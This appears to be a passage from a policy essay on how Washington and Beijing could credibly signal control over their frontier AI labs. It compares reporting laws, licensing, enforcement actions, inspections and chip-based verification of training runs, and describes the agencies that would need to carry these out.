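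Inspectors could check only the size of a lab's training runs, which would expose fewer of its secrets. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois act, leaves plenty of physical evidence. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days. A data centre that large might be visible in satellite images, and its electricity supplier would certainly know about it. But the lab could divide the work among several sites, or claim that the chips were answering customers' questions.

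In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch such false claims. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the lab would keep records of the data and settings it had used. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. Inspectors would also need to track who owned advanced chips, because a lab could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips.

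Verified reports would show that the labs had stayed below a limit on the size of training runs, but not that the government had made them do so, because the labs may not have wanted a larger run. The most informative outcome would be verified reports together with a government order that stopped a lab from exceeding the limit when it wanted to.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Can the rival observe it? | Could a government stage it? | Does it show the power to restrain? | Does it advertise the power to direct? |
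|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law with penalties | The text, but not what labs hide | Easily, by not enforcing it | Little, beyond making labs disclose | Little |
| Licensing law with penalties | The text and any public refusals | Yes, by approving everything | Yes, once officials refuse a lab | Yes, if approval depends on favours |
| Enforcement against a favoured lab | Yes, if officials announce it | Less easily if the loss is large and lasting | Yes, over that lab | Often, because the same threat can extract services |
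| Halted release that costs money | Yes, if the product was on sale or had a launch date | Yes, if the model was not ready | Over release, not training | Yes, if officials keep access to the model |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | In redacted reports | Only with a weak or dishonest auditor | Little, beyond making labs disclose and follow their own plans | Little |
| Chinese registration and assessment | Approvals, but not refusals | Yes, since nobody outside can check the tests | Yes, over public services | Yes, because officials shape the answers |
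| Outside inspection | Yes, if the rival trusts or supplies the inspectors | Yes, by hiding a second site | Yes, if a lab had resisted | Little, unless the inspectors are spies |
| Verified reports of training runs | Yes, at declared data centres | Yes, with undeclared chips | Only if an order also stops a run | Some, since officials learn where the computing power is |

An order against a favoured lab is the best evidence that a government can restrain its AI firms. Verified reports of training runs are the least threatening way to check compliance with a limit. No single signal does well on all four questions. Both governments have mostly relied on signals about releases, which are the easiest to see but provide the least information about training.

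### Why a rival might not be convinced

Stopping one lab may show only that a government was willing to confront that lab, whereas a promise of restraint covers the whole industry. Several different cases are therefore stronger evidence of control than one spectacular case. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Washington controls its labs. Seeing an act that is six times as likely if Washington has control as if it doesn't would raise this to 24 per cent, and a second, independent act of the same strength would raise it to 65 per cent. The second act would add much less if it involved the same lab, or if the analyst suspected the same officials of staging both.

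A rival's existing beliefs also affect how much weight it gives a signal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that rivals may believe American companies are closer to the government than they are, and cite research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program developed by DeepMind. The Chinese writers treated DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power, although it was a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Someone with that view would probably dismiss a public punishment of OpenAI as staged.

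Each government therefore needs to know what the other side doubts. Many Americans already believe that Beijing can stop any Chinese lab, so another crackdown would teach them little about control and might frighten them. Evidence of Beijing's intentions would be more useful, for instance if it accepted a limit that it would benefit from breaking. Some Chinese observers think capital runs American AI, and Washington would need to show them a lab obeying an order that costs it money. Others think the labs serve Washington and need evidence that labs can refuse to work for the state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may already have provided some.

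Yoder identifies the related problem that a rival often cannot tell which issue motivated a cooperative act. If Beijing blocked the release of a Chinese model, Americans might not know whether it feared losing control of the model or feared that the model would criticize the Communist Party.

A signal can also go out of date. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which very capable AI would bring such large gains that the consequences restraining a government today would no longer do so, and a "type shift" problem, in which leaders are replaced or change their minds. Both problems also apply to control over companies. A lab that obeys an order while it needs government licences might resist once its models run much of the economy, and a president who enforces a limit may have a successor who won't. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking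 his word to a foreign adversary, which would make public promises a weak safeguard against these changes.

They are more hopeful about rivals who are merely uncertain, since even modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a dangerous reaction. The same may hold for control over labs. Beijing would need enough confidence in Washington's control to think that holding back its own labs for the next year or two was less dangerous than racing, but it would not need proof that Washington could stop every lab forever.

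### What the bureaucracies would need first

To send or interpret most of these signals, both governments would need officials who understand the models and have the authority to act on what they find. Asia Society calls the current situation an "expertise-authority gap". It argues that without better agencies, even leaders who wanted an agreement would struggle to carry it out, though it does not claim that such agencies would remove the underlying mistrust.

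The US government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot license a model or block its release, and its agreements with the labs are voluntary. It has also had little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put its new executive order into effect, and unpublished evaluations cannot reassure anyone abroad.

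The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has some of the most relevant experience. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. But Beijing would hardly regard a nuclear weapons agency as a neutral judge of Anthropic's independence.

China's Cyberspace Administration has authority over public AI services but was not set up to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. Much of the expertise belongs to institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025. Some members test models, but the network itself does not, and it has no power over companies. The foreign ministry can talk to Americans about AI, but it cannot give orders to the security services, the industry ministry or the army. A Chinese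 diplomat could therefore give an American negotiator a sincere assurance without having any means of making a lab honour it.

Each government would first have to give one agency the right to demand information from labs, the staff to assess it and the authority to stop a training run, or get several agencies to work together reliably. The two countries' agencies would then have to agree on what counts as a large run or a serious accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus the planned incident channel on cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

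Officials could also find out in advance what the other side would accept as proof. CSET recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis, and in talks with competitors. In an exercise, Americans could announce that they had halted a lab's training run and ask the Chinese participants what evidence would convince them.
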